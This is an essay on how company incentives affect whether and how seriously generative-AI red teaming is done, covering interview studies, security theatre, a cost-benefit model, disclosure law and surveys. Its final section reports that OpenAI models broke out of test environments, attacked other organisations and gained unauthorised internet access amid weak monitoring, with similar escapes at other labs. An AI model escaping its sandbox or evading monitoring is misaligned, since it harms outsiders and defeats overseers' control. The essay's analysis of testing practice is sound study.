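# How organisational incentives shape whether generative AI red teaming is adopted and how seriously it is run

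## What red teaming is and how its workings inside companies have been studied

Red teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. With generative AI, which produces text, images, audio, video or code, testers mostly do this by conversing with the system, typing requests to try to draw out something the developer does not want, such as instructions for a weapon or a racist caricature. Large AI developers run such tests before major releases, and governments in the United States and Europe have written the practice into policy.

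A red teamer who does the job well brings bad news to the company that pays for the test, which may then have to do more engineering work, delay a launch or make an embarrassing disclosure. The company's goals, deadlines and chain of command therefore affect whether anyone runs a test, how hard the testers may push, and what happens to their findings, meaning the flaws they demonstrate and report.

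### From war games to chatbots

By the 1960s, the US military was using the term "red team" for the side that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour, while a "blue team" represented the United States. The idea is much older. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) lists the Roman Catholic Church's devil's advocates among its precursors, along with war games and the "tiger teams" that checked the reliability of aerospace vehicles.

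Computer security adopted red teaming through hackers. In the 1980s the press and governments portrayed hackers as criminals, but in 1998 the US Senate invited members of the hacker group L0pht to testify on security, and by the early 2010s Google and Facebook were paying outsiders who reported flaws. In computer security, a red team looks for ways to break into a system, as a penetration tester does, but also examines the people and procedures of the organisation around it. Will Pearce, a security practitioner whom Singh and colleagues interviewed, saw his job as persuading organisations to assess their risks properly rather than as breaking their models.

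Most red teaming of generative AI consists of prompting a model, with little attention to the organisation that built it. Testers look for offensive, false or biased output as well as security holes. Microsoft's AI red team, which dates from 2018, came to cover both. In 2022 DeepMind had one language model write attacks on another, OpenAI brought in experts to probe its image generator DALL·E 2, and Anthropic paid crowdworkers to make a chatbot misbehave. In August 2023 the security conference DEF CON hosted a public contest in which visitors attacked models from eight developers, looking for 21 kinds of failure.

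Some security specialists say that not all of this should be called red teaming. The disagreement is partly about professional territory, but it also matters in practice, because a company can truthfully announce that it has red-teamed a model whether volunteers spent an afternoon typing prompts or specialists worked on it for months.

### One exercise, step by step

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed testers in China, including a 27-year-old who works in a team of fifteen at a technology company. He said he reads up on new generative AI and possible threats, plans tests with his colleagues, sets up a test environment and simulates attacks. He then analyses the results, writes a report, and sends the problems and his suggested improvements to the departments concerned. Other people mostly handle the later steps, which are repair and the release decision (whether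 to launch, delay, restrict or withdraw the product).

Testers in companies seldom decide alone which risks to look for. Ren and colleagues found that they take hints from developers, negotiate with clients or work through a manager's checklist, while university researchers tend to choose for themselves. The choice is partly a matter of judgement, because nearly everyone agrees that a model should not leak private data but people disagree about what a fair answer looks like. Somebody, usually the system's owner, has to decide whose view of harm the test will use.

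Testers choose their own tactics during the attack, within limits the company sets. The company may give them only the access any customer has ("black-box"), some inside knowledge ("gray-box"), or full knowledge of the model and its training ("white-box"). It may also give them an open brief, which lets them discover harms nobody had thought of, or a list, which makes sure they cover the known ones. A practitioner whom Singh and colleagues call Paras had seen testers fall back on the listed categories even when they were free to go beyond them.

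The company decides who reads the red team's report and whether outsiders hear of it. A single alarming output is rarely enough to decide anything. "You cannot make a policy on one example," Paras said. Colleagues look for similar cases and check whether the pattern fits a harm the company already recognises. If it does not, they start defining a new category, which is slow. Because the company ranks what to measure first, a finding can wait at this stage for a long time without anyone rejecting it.

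The people who defend or repair the system are called the blue team. They can change a filter, alter users' prompts without showing them the change, or adjust the model with further training. An auditor told Singh and colleagues that a finding might contribute to such an adjustment but would not justify spending millions of dollars to retrain a large model from scratch. Cheaper fixes can also go wrong. In February 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of multiracial German soldiers of the Nazi era, which was widely attributed to a hidden fix that added diversity to users' image requests. The roles of attacker and defender can also overlap. Several of the Chinese testers, including the 27-year-old, had to propose remedies for the flaws they found.

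Managers decide whether to release a product, and they weigh the findings against everything else they want from it. The timing of red teaming affects how freely they can act on those findings. Eleven of the participants in *Organization Matters* placed red teaming after developers had built the software, and four placed it just before public release, when deep changes are most expensive. Practitioners in the American-led study mostly defended late testing. One reason is that testers know by then what the product is for. Another is that a developer cannot take back a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, after publishing them, so the last check before publication is especially important.

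### Adoption and seriousness

Adoption is a company's decision to carry out red teaming and pay for it, which is a separate question from how seriously the company runs it. The signs of adoption are fairly easy to see, such as a permanent team, a contract with outside testers, or time for testing in the release calendar. Adoption can be partial. One industry practitioner told Singh and colleagues that her team ran a full exercise only for major releases, because running one for every small change would cost too much and slow down experiments.

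A test is serious to the extent that it could reveal bad news and change a decision. Seriousness is harder to observe than adoption, and a company can do well on one aspect of it and badly on another. The signs below draw largely on the bank of questions for planning such tests that Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) set out in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*.

| Aspect | Points to a serious test | Points to a weak one |
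|---|---|---|
| Time | Testers can follow up a lead and try again after a repair | A short slot just before launch |
| Staff | Enough people, with expertise that fits the risk | Whoever happens to be free |
| Access | The version due for release, and a version without safeguards where that helps | Only what the public sees |
| Scope | Testers may add harms that nobody listed | A fixed list that the defenders already know |
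| Independence | Testers lose nothing by reporting a serious flaw | The manager responsible for the launch can stop the attack |
| Follow-up | A limit on acceptable risk set beforehand, a named person in charge of repairs, a retest | A report that nobody has to answer |

The number of red team findings is a poor measure by itself. Testers may report few findings because the system is safe or because they looked in the wrong places, and they may report many because they counted the same easy attack repeatedly.

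Red teamers and auditors mean different things by independence. An auditor should have no stake in the company under audit. A red team is supposed to improve the organisation it tests and needs to know it well, so for a red team independence means freedom of judgement. Testers who don't know the organisation well enough are unsure where to begin, but too much familiarity makes them complacent.

### Security theatre and decoupling

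Feffer and colleagues reviewed the field in 2024 and found no agreement on what a red-teaming exercise was. They compared six publicly reported cases: Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the DEF CON contest. They also surveyed the research literature and read public comments sent to the US standards agency NIST. All those models are long out of date, and the review is now most useful as a record of the practice in its first years.

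The exercises differed in purpose, in the version of the system tested, in the setting (who tested, by what methods and with what resources) and in the decisions that followed. Some developers tested for a specific danger, such as risks to national security, and others for "harmful" behaviour in general. Some ran one round, while others used early results to choose the next target. The setting affected what testers found, because crowdworkers with limited time kept returning to areas where a harmful answer was easy to get, so risks that take more effort to expose could go untested. Developers followed no standard for publishing results. Examples of harmful output were made public in three of the six cases, and in only one of those did the developer release the full set of 38,961 attacks.

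Feffer and colleagues drew their charge of "security theatre", a term for precautions that reassure people more than they protect them, from this variety. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, since revoked, mentioned red teaming eight times and defined it as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The definition does not specify which flaws to look for, who should take part, or what anyone must do with the results. If the term covers so much, a regulator learns very little from a developer's statement that it has red-teamed a model, yet such statements were serving as an answer to every worry about safety. Feffer and colleagues aimed their charge at this use of the term, and allowed that companies might be red teaming effectively in private. Since they had only public material, they could show that outsiders were unable to tell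 a strong test from a weak one, but not that the tests were weak.

Organisation theory has more exact terms for the same suspicion. Decoupling is a gap between what an organisation professes and what it does or achieves, and Ren and colleagues take two forms of it from a 2012 review by Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell. In one, policy-practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a policy but fails to carry it out. For example, a developer might promise expert testing before every major launch, but its managers then skip the test because a launch is running late.

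In means-ends decoupling, an organisation does what it promised, but the activity does not serve its purpose. In a small example from Anthropic's early work with crowdworkers, some workers found that they could finish more tasks, and earn more, by writing one template ("tell me an insulting term for X that starts with a Y") and changing X and Y. These were real attacks and they added to the total, but the developer learned almost nothing from each additional one.

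A dated test log would reveal a broken promise to test. Means-ends decoupling is harder to detect, because one has to know what the test could have found, and it can develop without anyone acting in bad faith. Theorists expect it where it is hard to tell whether a practice works. Organisations in that position tend to build increasingly complex internal structures, reform themselves repeatedly, and divert resources from the original goal.

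### Three interview studies

Researchers have mostly had to learn which of these things happens inside companies by asking the people who work there. *Organization Matters* is the study that deals most directly with the organisation's influence. Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people involved in red teaming or close to it, across several sectors in China. They recruited through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked the first participants to suggest others (snowball sampling). They turned away two people who tested AI for textile factories, because that work concerned faulty cloth rather than harm to users. The participants included testers employed by technology companies, testers from outsourcing firms, engineers who did red teaming on the side, a product manager, an outside expert on crisis management and five university researchers. The first two interviews were pilots, and the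 other 15 lasted 46 minutes on average.

Two coders read a first batch of transcripts independently and labelled what they saw, without a fixed list of labels, and the team settled disagreements by discussion. They then sorted the material with the help of a model from media research that separates influences on people's work by level, from the individual up to society. They kept the individual and organisational levels and added technology. The result was 266 codes in 31 categories, from which they distilled three "organisational dynamics":

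- Organisational resistance is refusal or delay when a finding calls for a costly change.
- Organisational inertia is a state in which habits and working relationships keep the red team from finding much.
- Organisational mediocracy (their spelling) means fixing only the worst cases, enough to escape punishment or notice.

The accounts behind these terms vividly describe thin resources, bosses who wanted the defenders to win and a preference for minimal compliance, but it is unclear how far they generalise. The study had only seventeen participants, and snowball sampling tends to bring in acquaintances. The first two participants both tested for racial and religious bias in teams of eight, and may well have been colleagues. More than half of the group had under a year's experience of red teaming, and the university researchers could say less about working under a product deadline. Only two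 participants were women, so the study's claims about the unequal treatment of female testers rest on very few people's accounts.

Ren and colleagues also had no company records, such as test reports or release minutes, to check against what participants told them. Only the testers described the executives who pressured them, and those executives might have explained themselves differently. The study is therefore good evidence that these pressures exist and of how they work in particular cases, but it does not show how common they are, in China or elsewhere. For example, the count of eleven participants who described late testing is not an estimate of the rate across the industry.

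For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, an IBM-led team (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) interviewed people who had created or reused red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts meant to provoke bad output. The team searched public repositories for these datasets, identified 107 suitable practitioners, ranked them by how widely others used their work, and invited 76. Of the 22 who agreed, twelve had created datasets and ten had reused existing ones. The researchers built each interview around the participant's published work to discourage people from remembering their methods as tidier than they were, a check the Chinese study lacked. However, 15 of the 22 were doctoral students, and only three of the 16 people invited from industry took part. The team chose interviews over observation partly because companies keep their red teaming confidential.

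Their study shows that part of a test's scope may be fixed before any company plans the test, though it barely covers managers or launches. People who reused a dataset generally adopted its definition of harm and rarely questioned it. One participant focused mostly on illegal activity because he thought fake news about celebrities was less severe. Nineteen of the 22 participants studied single exchanges, though a model that first refuses a dangerous request may comply after several turns. A company that tests with such material inherits these choices, whatever its own incentives are.

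*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a joint project of the research institute Data & Society and the non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, has the widest range of informants. Singh and colleagues interviewed 26 people from industry, government and universities, including contractors who had tested models for several companies. They too used snowball sampling, starting from their own professional networks. They also attended three public events: the DEF CON contest, a test of chatbots' answers about elections, and a community event in Tulsa, Oklahoma. Unlike the other two teams, they therefore observed red teaming directly, but only in public exercises, not inside a company. They were also partly involved in what they observed, since the Alliance had helped to host the DEF CON contest.

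Singh and colleagues contribute evidence on what happens after testers report flaws. Companies rarely told hired testers what they had done about the flaws, and one expert who had taken part in an exercise could not say whether his findings had changed anything except perhaps the safety filters. The interviews for which they give dates all took place between August and December 2023, when many developers were still working out their procedures.

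## What a company gains and loses by testing its own AI

A company pays for red teaming so that it can find its AI's faults before the public does. With Microsoft's chatbot Tay, the public found them first. Microsoft put Tay on Twitter in March 2016, where it was supposed to learn from the people it talked to. Fortune (2016) reported that within 24 hours, pranksters from message boards such as 4chan had steered it into offensive conversations, and it was soon posting racist and sexist messages of its own. Microsoft shut Tay down and apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016).

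Peter Lee, the Microsoft research executive who wrote the apology for Tay, said the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a "critical oversight" about this one. He did not explain what the oversight was. Microsoft later assigned Natasha Crampton's responsible-AI office to write internal rules to prevent a repeat. According to ITPro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?*, the office assesses projects for sensitive uses, such as those that could infringe people's rights. It also tries to improve communication between developers, sales staff and public-facing teams, which was poor when Tay came out.

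Microsoft's AI red team dates from 2018, two years after Tay, and Microsoft has attributed its founding to the spread of AI systems in general rather than to the scandal. CSO's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) puts the start in 2019. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who started the team, told CSO of a running joke that everyone in the field would fit into a 14-foot catamaran. At first his team attacked machine-learning systems much as security teams attacked other software, but its tool broke when OpenAI's GPT-4 arrived. Generative AI also led the team to look beyond security holes, as Ray explained in an article for Microsoft. By early 2025 the team had tested more than 100 generative AI products, Siva Kumar wrote in SC Media.

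### What a company stands to gain

The most obvious gain is avoiding losses, which vary enormously in size. An ordinary security incident costs a few million dollars or less. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the average data breach at $4.99 million. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), an analysis of the same report, gives $5.89 million for prompt injection incidents, in which an attacker inserts instructions that override the model's own. Stephens's *Some CISOs Feel Prepared for AI, Some Don’t* cites a survey by HackerOne, a company that sells red teaming, which found a median cost of about $803,000 per attack.

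A scandal that reaches a court can cost far more. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading users about the safety of children on its social media platforms. Meta said it would appeal. The penalty was about 0.025 per cent of the company's market value, and Newsday (2026) reported that Meta's shares were up 5 per cent on the afternoon of the verdict.

It is less clear how much testing reduces these losses. HackerOne (2026) found that organisations testing at least 91 per cent of their AI systems were 16 per cent less likely to report an AI-related incident than those testing fewer. In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), organisations that hired people to attack their systems had breach costs about $184,000 below average. Neither figure shows that testing caused the difference, because a company with the money and discipline to test its systems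 probably does other things well too.

Customers give a company another reason to test. In a survey by the testing company Applause (2025), 65 per cent of users had run into problems with generative AI in the previous three months, and 17 per cent had received offensive content. Thirty per cent had swapped one service for another, which suggests that leaving is easy, though the survey does not establish that the problems drove them away. Testers who look for harm also come across ordinary faults. Applause's *The State of Digital Quality in Testing AI 2026* (2026) describes a credit card company that wanted to launch a chatbot for restaurant recommendations. Outside testers found that the chatbot often ignored the cuisine they asked for and misunderstood words such as "romantic", and the company delayed the release. A company may also gain good publicity from announcing that it tests.

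Testing can also protect a company in court. Under American negligence law, a company has to pay for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. An article in Lawfare explains that courts generally treat a failure to follow the industry's safety practices as strong evidence of negligence. According to Noema, if a developer does all the standard red teaming and evaluation, and a criminal then tricks the model into running a scam, a court is unlikely to hold the developer liable, probably even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were weak. Another Lawfare article notes, however, that following industry standards is not enough when the whole industry is careless. Still, because the legal benefit comes largely from having run the customary tests, whatever they found, it encourages companies to adopt red teaming more reliably than it encourages them to do it seriously.

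### What testing costs

The company pays for testers, tools and computing power, and it has to keep paying. Microsoft's red team drew eight lessons from its first 100 products, and the last is that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete (reprinted in Schneier (2025), *On Generative AI Security*). Each new version of a model, and each new tool that a company connects to it, can bring new flaws. In Applause's 2026 survey, 29.6 per cent of respondents said that spending on AI testing had grown faster than spending on development over the past year, 22.9 per cent said the opposite, and 9.9 per cent had no dedicated budget for AI testing.

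Fixing a serious flaw may cost a company more than the test that found it. Engineers have to stop other work to repair it, the launch may slip and a competitor may release a product first. These costs rise when the test comes late, after other teams have built on the flawed part. Some products have little margin to absorb the expense. In the same survey, 44.1 per cent said their organisation had switched off live AI features within the past year because running them cost more than they were worth.

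A red team's report also records when the company learned of a danger, and opposing lawyers may later use it as evidence in court.

### A simple decision rule

A little arithmetic shows how these gains and costs fit together. The rule below is an illustration with invented numbers and does not estimate any real company's position. It uses six quantities:

- p is the chance that the product has a serious flaw.
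- d is the chance that the test finds the flaw if it exists.
- q is the chance that an unrepaired flaw causes harm after release.
- L is the company's loss if that happens.
- F is the cost of repairing the flaw, including any delay.
- C is the cost of the test.

A company that does not test loses p·q·L on average. A company that tests always pays C. With probability p·d it finds a flaw, pays F to repair it, and avoids an average loss of q·L. With probability p·(1 − d) the test misses the flaw, and the company runs the same risk as if it had not tested. The average net gain from testing is therefore p·d·(q·L − F) − C, so the company gains from testing when p·d·(q·L − F) > C.

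The rule assumes that the company fixes every flaw it finds, that the fixes work and that the test raises no false alarms. It also assumes that the company cares only about average results.

Suppose that p = 0.2, d = 0.5, q = 0.3, L = $50 million and C = $0.5 million. The test then has a one-in-ten chance of finding a flaw, and leaving that flaw in place would cost the company $15 million on average.

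| Situation | Loss counted (L) | Repair and delay (F) | Net gain from testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early discovery | 50 | 5 | 0.1 × (15 − 5) − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Late discovery | 50 | 12 | 0.1 × (15 − 12) − 0.5 = −0.2 |
| Late discovery, with everyone's losses counted | 200 | 12 | 0.1 × (60 − 12) − 0.5 = 4.3 |

In the second row, the company would still repair a flaw it knew about, because 12 is less than 15, but looking for one would not be worthwhile. With these numbers, looking stops being worthwhile once the repair costs more than 10. When the repair costs between 10 and 15, the company fixes the flaw only if someone else finds it and reports it for free.

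The third row uses the same test and the same expensive repair, but adds the harm to users and bystanders, which economists call an externality, to the company's own loss. Testing is now worth 4.3 million, so the company would be turning down a test that is very valuable to everyone else. Lawsuits, fines and lost customers make the company bear more of that harm, which narrows the gap between what testing is worth to the company and what it is worth overall.

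The rule also applies to how thorough a test the company buys. A token test might cost only 0.05 and have a one-in-ten chance of finding the flaw. When discovery comes late, the token test gains the company 0.01, while the proper test loses it 0.2. If we count everyone's losses, however, the token test gains 0.91 and the proper test 4.3. When discovery comes early and repairs are cheap, the proper test is also better for the company, gaining it 0.5 against 0.15. So a company that follows its own interest may well adopt red teaming but choose a weak version of it, especially when repairs are expensive.

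Much depends on L. If the worst outcome the company fears is an ordinary data breach costing about 5 million, the flaw costs it only 1.5 million on average, and it would not pay for even the cheapest repair in the table, let alone pay somebody to find the flaw.

### When a company would rather not know

In the table, the company always repairs the flaws it finds. Suppose instead that the repair costs 20. That is more than the average loss of 15, so a company that looks only at its own costs will release the product with the flaw. Testing then cannot save it money, and if nobody ever learned the result, the company would lose only the 0.5 it spent on the test.

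But people may learn that the company ignored a warning. Suppose a record of this would raise the company's loss from 50 to 60, because a jury punishes knowing neglect more harshly than ignorance. This adds an average of 0.3 to the cost of the test (a one-in-ten chance of finding the flaw, times 0.3, times the extra 10), bringing the total to 0.8. The company is better off not testing, a choice economists call strategic ignorance.

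A harsher penalty for knowing about a flaw encourages a company to repair it once found, but discourages the company from testing in the first place. If the record raised the loss to 80, a company that knew of the flaw would repair it, since the repair would cost 20 and running the risk would cost 24 on average. But before testing, the same company would have even more reason not to test. A finding would force it to spend 20 to remove a risk it had valued at 15, which would raise the total cost of testing to 1.0.

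Courts can instead encourage testing by penalising companies that skip it. Suppose the record of an ignored warning again adds 10 to the loss, and a company that skipped the customary tests pays an extra 20. Skipping the tests then costs 1.2 on average, more than the 0.8 that testing costs, so the company tests. It still does not want to find anything, so its ideal test would satisfy a court and miss the flaw. Means-ends decoupling can therefore result from calculation as well as habit.

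The New Mexico case against Meta suggests that lawyers can use both a company's test results and its failure to test as evidence against it. Jurors reviewed a large amount of internal correspondence and reports, and concluded that Meta had concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms. During the trial, Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) reported on unfavourable tests. The same day, Damon McCoy, a computer science expert, testified that according to internal documents Meta had released its Reels and chatbot features without proper testing (Hughes, 2026, *Meta 'shipped' products without proper testing, expert says in New Mexico trial*). The case mainly concerned social media, and the jury applied a law against unfair trade practices, so it settles little about how courts will treat a red team's report on an AI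 model.

Nobody knows how often AI companies skip tests to avoid learning the results. A manager's decision not to order a test leaves little trace, and the manager can always give a respectable reason, such as lack of time.

### Can compulsory disclosure backfire?

A government might respond by requiring companies to disclose what they know about the risks of their products. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, showed that this can leave everyone knowing less, because a company can avoid having anything to disclose by not investigating the risks.

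In the model, each company sells a different product and does not know at first how much harm that product will do. The company can pay to find out, at a price that varies between companies. Buyers know the general spread of risks but not the risk of a particular product, and they draw sensible conclusions from what a company tells them and from its silence. The starting assumption is that the company is not liable for any harm.

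When disclosure is voluntary, companies publish good test results and withhold bad ones. Buyers become suspicious of companies that publish nothing, but only up to a point, because those companies may not have tested. A company that withholds bad results can therefore be mistaken for one that never tested.

An invented example shows how this affects the value of a test. A product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. The company earns 10 if buyers know it is safe, 2 if they know it is dangerous, and 5 if they know it is untested.

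- With compulsory disclosure, a company that tests earns 10 or 2, which averages 6. Without the test it earns 5, so the test is worth 1.
- With voluntary disclosure, buyers distrust every silent company a little, and silence earns 4, say. A company that tests earns 10 if the news is good and 4 if it buries bad news, which averages 7. Without the test it earns 4, so the test is worth 3.

A company whose test costs between 1 and 3 will test only if it may keep the result to itself. Polinsky and Shavell proved that a test is always worth more to the company under voluntary disclosure than under compulsory disclosure. Either rule can still turn out better for society, because compulsory disclosure gives buyers everything companies know, while voluntary disclosure leads companies to learn more but hide the worst of it.

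Whether this result holds depends on the liability rule. It holds under a negligence rule, because companies in the model take exactly the care the law demands and so never have to pay. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm however careful it was, so buyers know they will be compensated and need not worry about the risk. Compulsory disclosure then makes no difference, and the company still has a reason to learn about the risk because it can set its price accordingly. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* also finds that the choice between compulsory disclosure and liability depends on whether the company faces substantial liability for the harm.

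The model fits AI imperfectly. In the model, a product harms the people who buy it, whereas a chatbot that helps a criminal harms strangers. More importantly, companies in the model must decide how carefully to make the product before they learn how dangerous it is, so what they learn can affect the price and who buys but cannot lead to a repair. Red teaming is largely about finding flaws in order to fix them. A company that can fix a flaw cheaply can then report a safe product, so a duty to disclose should not discourage it much from testing. The duty is more likely to discourage a company that faces an expensive repair, which already has a reason to prefer not knowing about the flaw.

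The direct solution is to require testing as well as disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if a government could perfectly control how much companies find out, it should make them disclose all of it, but they doubt that regulators know enough to control this well. American rules required manufacturers to test bicycle brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds but not for a heavier one, and to expose mattresses to a flame for 30 minutes but not to test whether the smoke was poisonous. A required list of attacks on a chatbot could have similar gaps, but buyers would still learn more from a narrow compulsory test than from none.

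### How many organisations red team their AI

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 suggest that most ordinary businesses do not red team their AI, though each survey's sponsor has something to sell. IBM's annual report, which the Ponemon Institute researches, provides the figures for breached organisations. HackerOne surveyed large companies, and Applause surveyed people who build and test software. *THE Journal's Education's AI Safety Blind Spot (2026)* reported a figure for schools and universities from Kiteworks, a data-security company.

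| Survey | Who answered | What the sponsor sells | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2026 (from ComplexDiscovery) | 602 organisations that had suffered a data breach | Security products | 25% red team their AI, up from 22% in 2025 |
| Applause, 2025 | Software professionals, in a sample of over 4,400 that included consumers | Software testing | 33% use red teaming |
| HackerOne, 2026 | 303 security leaders at organisations with revenue of at least $250 million | Red teaming and other security tests | 66% formally test at least 61% of their AI systems |
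| Kiteworks, 2026 (from THE Journal) | 225 security, IT and risk leaders in ten industries | Data-security software | 6% of education organisations have red teamed their AI |

HackerOne's much higher figure covers formal security testing of all kinds, and the company screened for respondents who helped to track, manage or test AI systems, so the two figures do not conflict. HackerOne also advertises a 28-point "AI Security Gap", calculated by subtracting the 66 per cent from the 94 per cent of organisations that had added AI systems in the past year. These percentages measure different things, so subtracting one from the other does not measure how much AI goes untested.

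The Kiteworks figure of 6 per cent for education is very unreliable. If the 225 respondents were spread evenly over ten industries, about 22 worked in education, and 6 per cent of 22 is one or two people.

The IBM survey is the most useful of the four because its researchers asked about red teaming by name in two successive years. However, they chose the sample by judgement, and they say it leans towards organisations with better-developed security. The 25 per cent may also not be a share of the whole sample. In its announcement, IBM (2025) gave the matching figure for audits as a share of organisations with an AI policy. If the red teaming figure has the same basis, only about 8 per cent of the whole 2026 sample red teamed their AI, since 32 per cent had a policy.

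Suffering a breach does not reliably lead a company to test its own systems. In IBM's 2025 survey, 49 per cent of breached organisations planned to spend more on security afterwards, and 32 per cent of those planned to put money into testing their systems by attacking them. This is about one in six of all the breached organisations.

These surveys provide little information about frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable models, because most respondents use AI or build products on another company's model. The legal argument also differs between the two groups. A frontier developer that skipped red teaming would be departing from what its rivals do, but a retailer with a chatbot could still argue that most businesses like it do not red team. The percentages also don't show how serious the testing is. Applause found in 2026 that some teams leave red teaming to the developers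 who built the system, who can easily miss flaws in their own work.

### What the rule leaves out

Nobody knows p or q precisely, and the people who decide whether to test do not personally receive the gains or bear the losses. The decision rule leaves this out by treating a company as one person who knows all the numbers and adds them up. A manager whose bonus depends on a launch date is hurt by a delay immediately, but the harm that a test would have prevented may come years later, when that manager works somewhere else. The manager could therefore turn down a test that would benefit the company.

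The people who argue for testing may have little to gain either. Ren and colleagues cite earlier research that found responsible-AI work, the broader effort to make AI fair and safe, rarely advances anyone's career. Co-workers treat it as a chore, and managers often hand it to women and members of other under-represented groups. Someone who raises an ethical concern just before a launch may also take a personal risk.

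Professional norms, however, can lead a company to test more than its own costs and benefits would justify. In a survey that Ren and colleagues cite, 98 per cent of leading experts on advanced AI agreed at least somewhat that developers should assess risks before release and bring in outside red teams, among other measures. Specialists carry these expectations from job to job, and a company that wants to hire them may have to meet them.

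Some people also care about the harm itself. One of the Chinese testers said he found red teaming "very meaningful", and another compared red teams to security guards. Executives may feel the same, though it is hard to tell from outside. Meta's lawyer told the New Mexico jury that the company invests in safety both because it is right and because it is "good for business", and when both motives favour the same decision, nobody can tell which one led to it. The motives conflict when a test would lose the company money, as with late discovery in the table. Other people's losses in that case come to 150 million, so a company that gave them even a twentieth of the weight it gives its own would order the test.

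## How much time, staff and computing power the testers get

In the decision rule p·d·(q·L − F) > C, the testers' time, staff and computing power mostly affect d, the chance that they find a serious flaw if there is one. A company can cut d sharply without cancelling the test, and can still describe the test in the system card, the report on tests and risks that it publishes with a model.

### Time

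Most of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed described testing that started late, when flaws cost more to fix. Late findings are also less welcome, because a flaw in the basic design casts doubt on choices people have spent months carrying out.

A late start also gives the company a reason to keep the test short. In the worked example, which uses invented figures, a product has a one-in-five chance of a serious flaw, and leaving the flaw in place costs the company $15 million on average. Suppose a few more weeks of testing would raise the chance of finding it from 50 to 80 per cent.

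- If the repair costs $5 million, those weeks are worth 0.2 × 0.3 × (15 − 5) = $0.6 million to the company.
- If the repair costs $12 million because the test came late, they are worth 0.2 × 0.3 × (15 − 12) = $0.18 million.

Extra weeks of testing also cost more near the launch, because each one may delay sales. A company that tests late will therefore tend to test briefly, even if nobody there wants to hide anything.

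The extra weeks let testers make more attempts, which a company could get sooner by hiring more testers. They also allow for work that has to happen in order. A tester notices an odd answer, tries variations until a pattern appears, reports it, waits for a repair and then attacks the repaired system. If engineers need four days to change a filter, a one-week test ends before anyone can find out whether the new filter works.

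The first public dispute over testing time at a frontier developer concerned GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. That July, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests into one week and that employees had protested. Futurism took the headline of its article, *We basically failed at the process*, from a source's verdict. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*, OpenAI sent the party invitations before the safety team had run its tests.

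OpenAI conceded that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but denied cutting corners. In an account carried by the Sun Journal, a company representative said he had realised time would be tight, and in April had agreed on a "fallback plan" with the company's leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also held dry runs in the weeks before the launch. It booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that they could start as soon as the model arrived.

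These accounts are compatible. The fallback plan counts in OpenAI's favour because it made a serious finding easier to act on. The company would have launched a different model rather than cancel the event. The dry runs helped testers get more done in the week. But preparation could not give them more time with the finished model, so they would still have missed a danger that takes a month to uncover.

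In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine some new models. Testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them told the newspaper that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

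The GPT-4 tester's remark is one person's recollection, but it is unusually direct evidence of what a short test misses. A one-week test would have ended about seven weeks before those discoveries. But much about GPT-4 was new to its testers. People who test its successors start with a long list of attacks that have worked before, so they may need less time to test as thoroughly.

### "On time"

*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The New York Times, September 2026) described emails in which two employees told top executives they were worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The tests were meant to measure the models' capabilities and help secure them. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added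 no security measures afterwards. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked other organisations. A review of the company's records found earlier unauthorised internet access that nobody had noticed.

Monitoring takes time because engineers have to set up the recording before a test starts and somebody has to read what was recorded. It is easy to drop when a launch date is close because the test still produces a score without it. The score measures only how well the model did its task, not what else it did along the way, so the lack of monitoring is hard to see in the results. Hurrying a test of any model, including a chatbot, may mean missing a flaw, but tests of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, can also do damage themselves. If they are hurried, they may hurt people outside the company, who have no say in the schedule.

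杨 (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, summarised the report for Chinese readers in more detail. Two employees said that people inside OpenAI had raised concerns for months about weak monitoring during tests, and that the company had ignored the concerns or acted very slowly. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security company Abundant Security, thought OpenAI's security was about what one would expect of a laboratory that had grown enormously in four years and prioritised beating rivals over strengthening its own systems.

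Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, replied that the company took every safety report and concern seriously and had internal channels for them. He said the company had kept developing its safety work as its models improved, but recognised that it had to improve faster. He added that it had slowed some of its AI development and was strengthening the safeguards around research and testing. In 杨's account, Pusateri did not dispute that executives had given release dates as their reason.

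The reporters had seen the messages, so this is stronger evidence than a remembered conversation. It shows that executives put the schedule ahead of a specific warning about testing, but not that the monitoring the employees wanted would have stopped the models. Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed similar escapes, so haste at OpenAI can't be the whole explanation.

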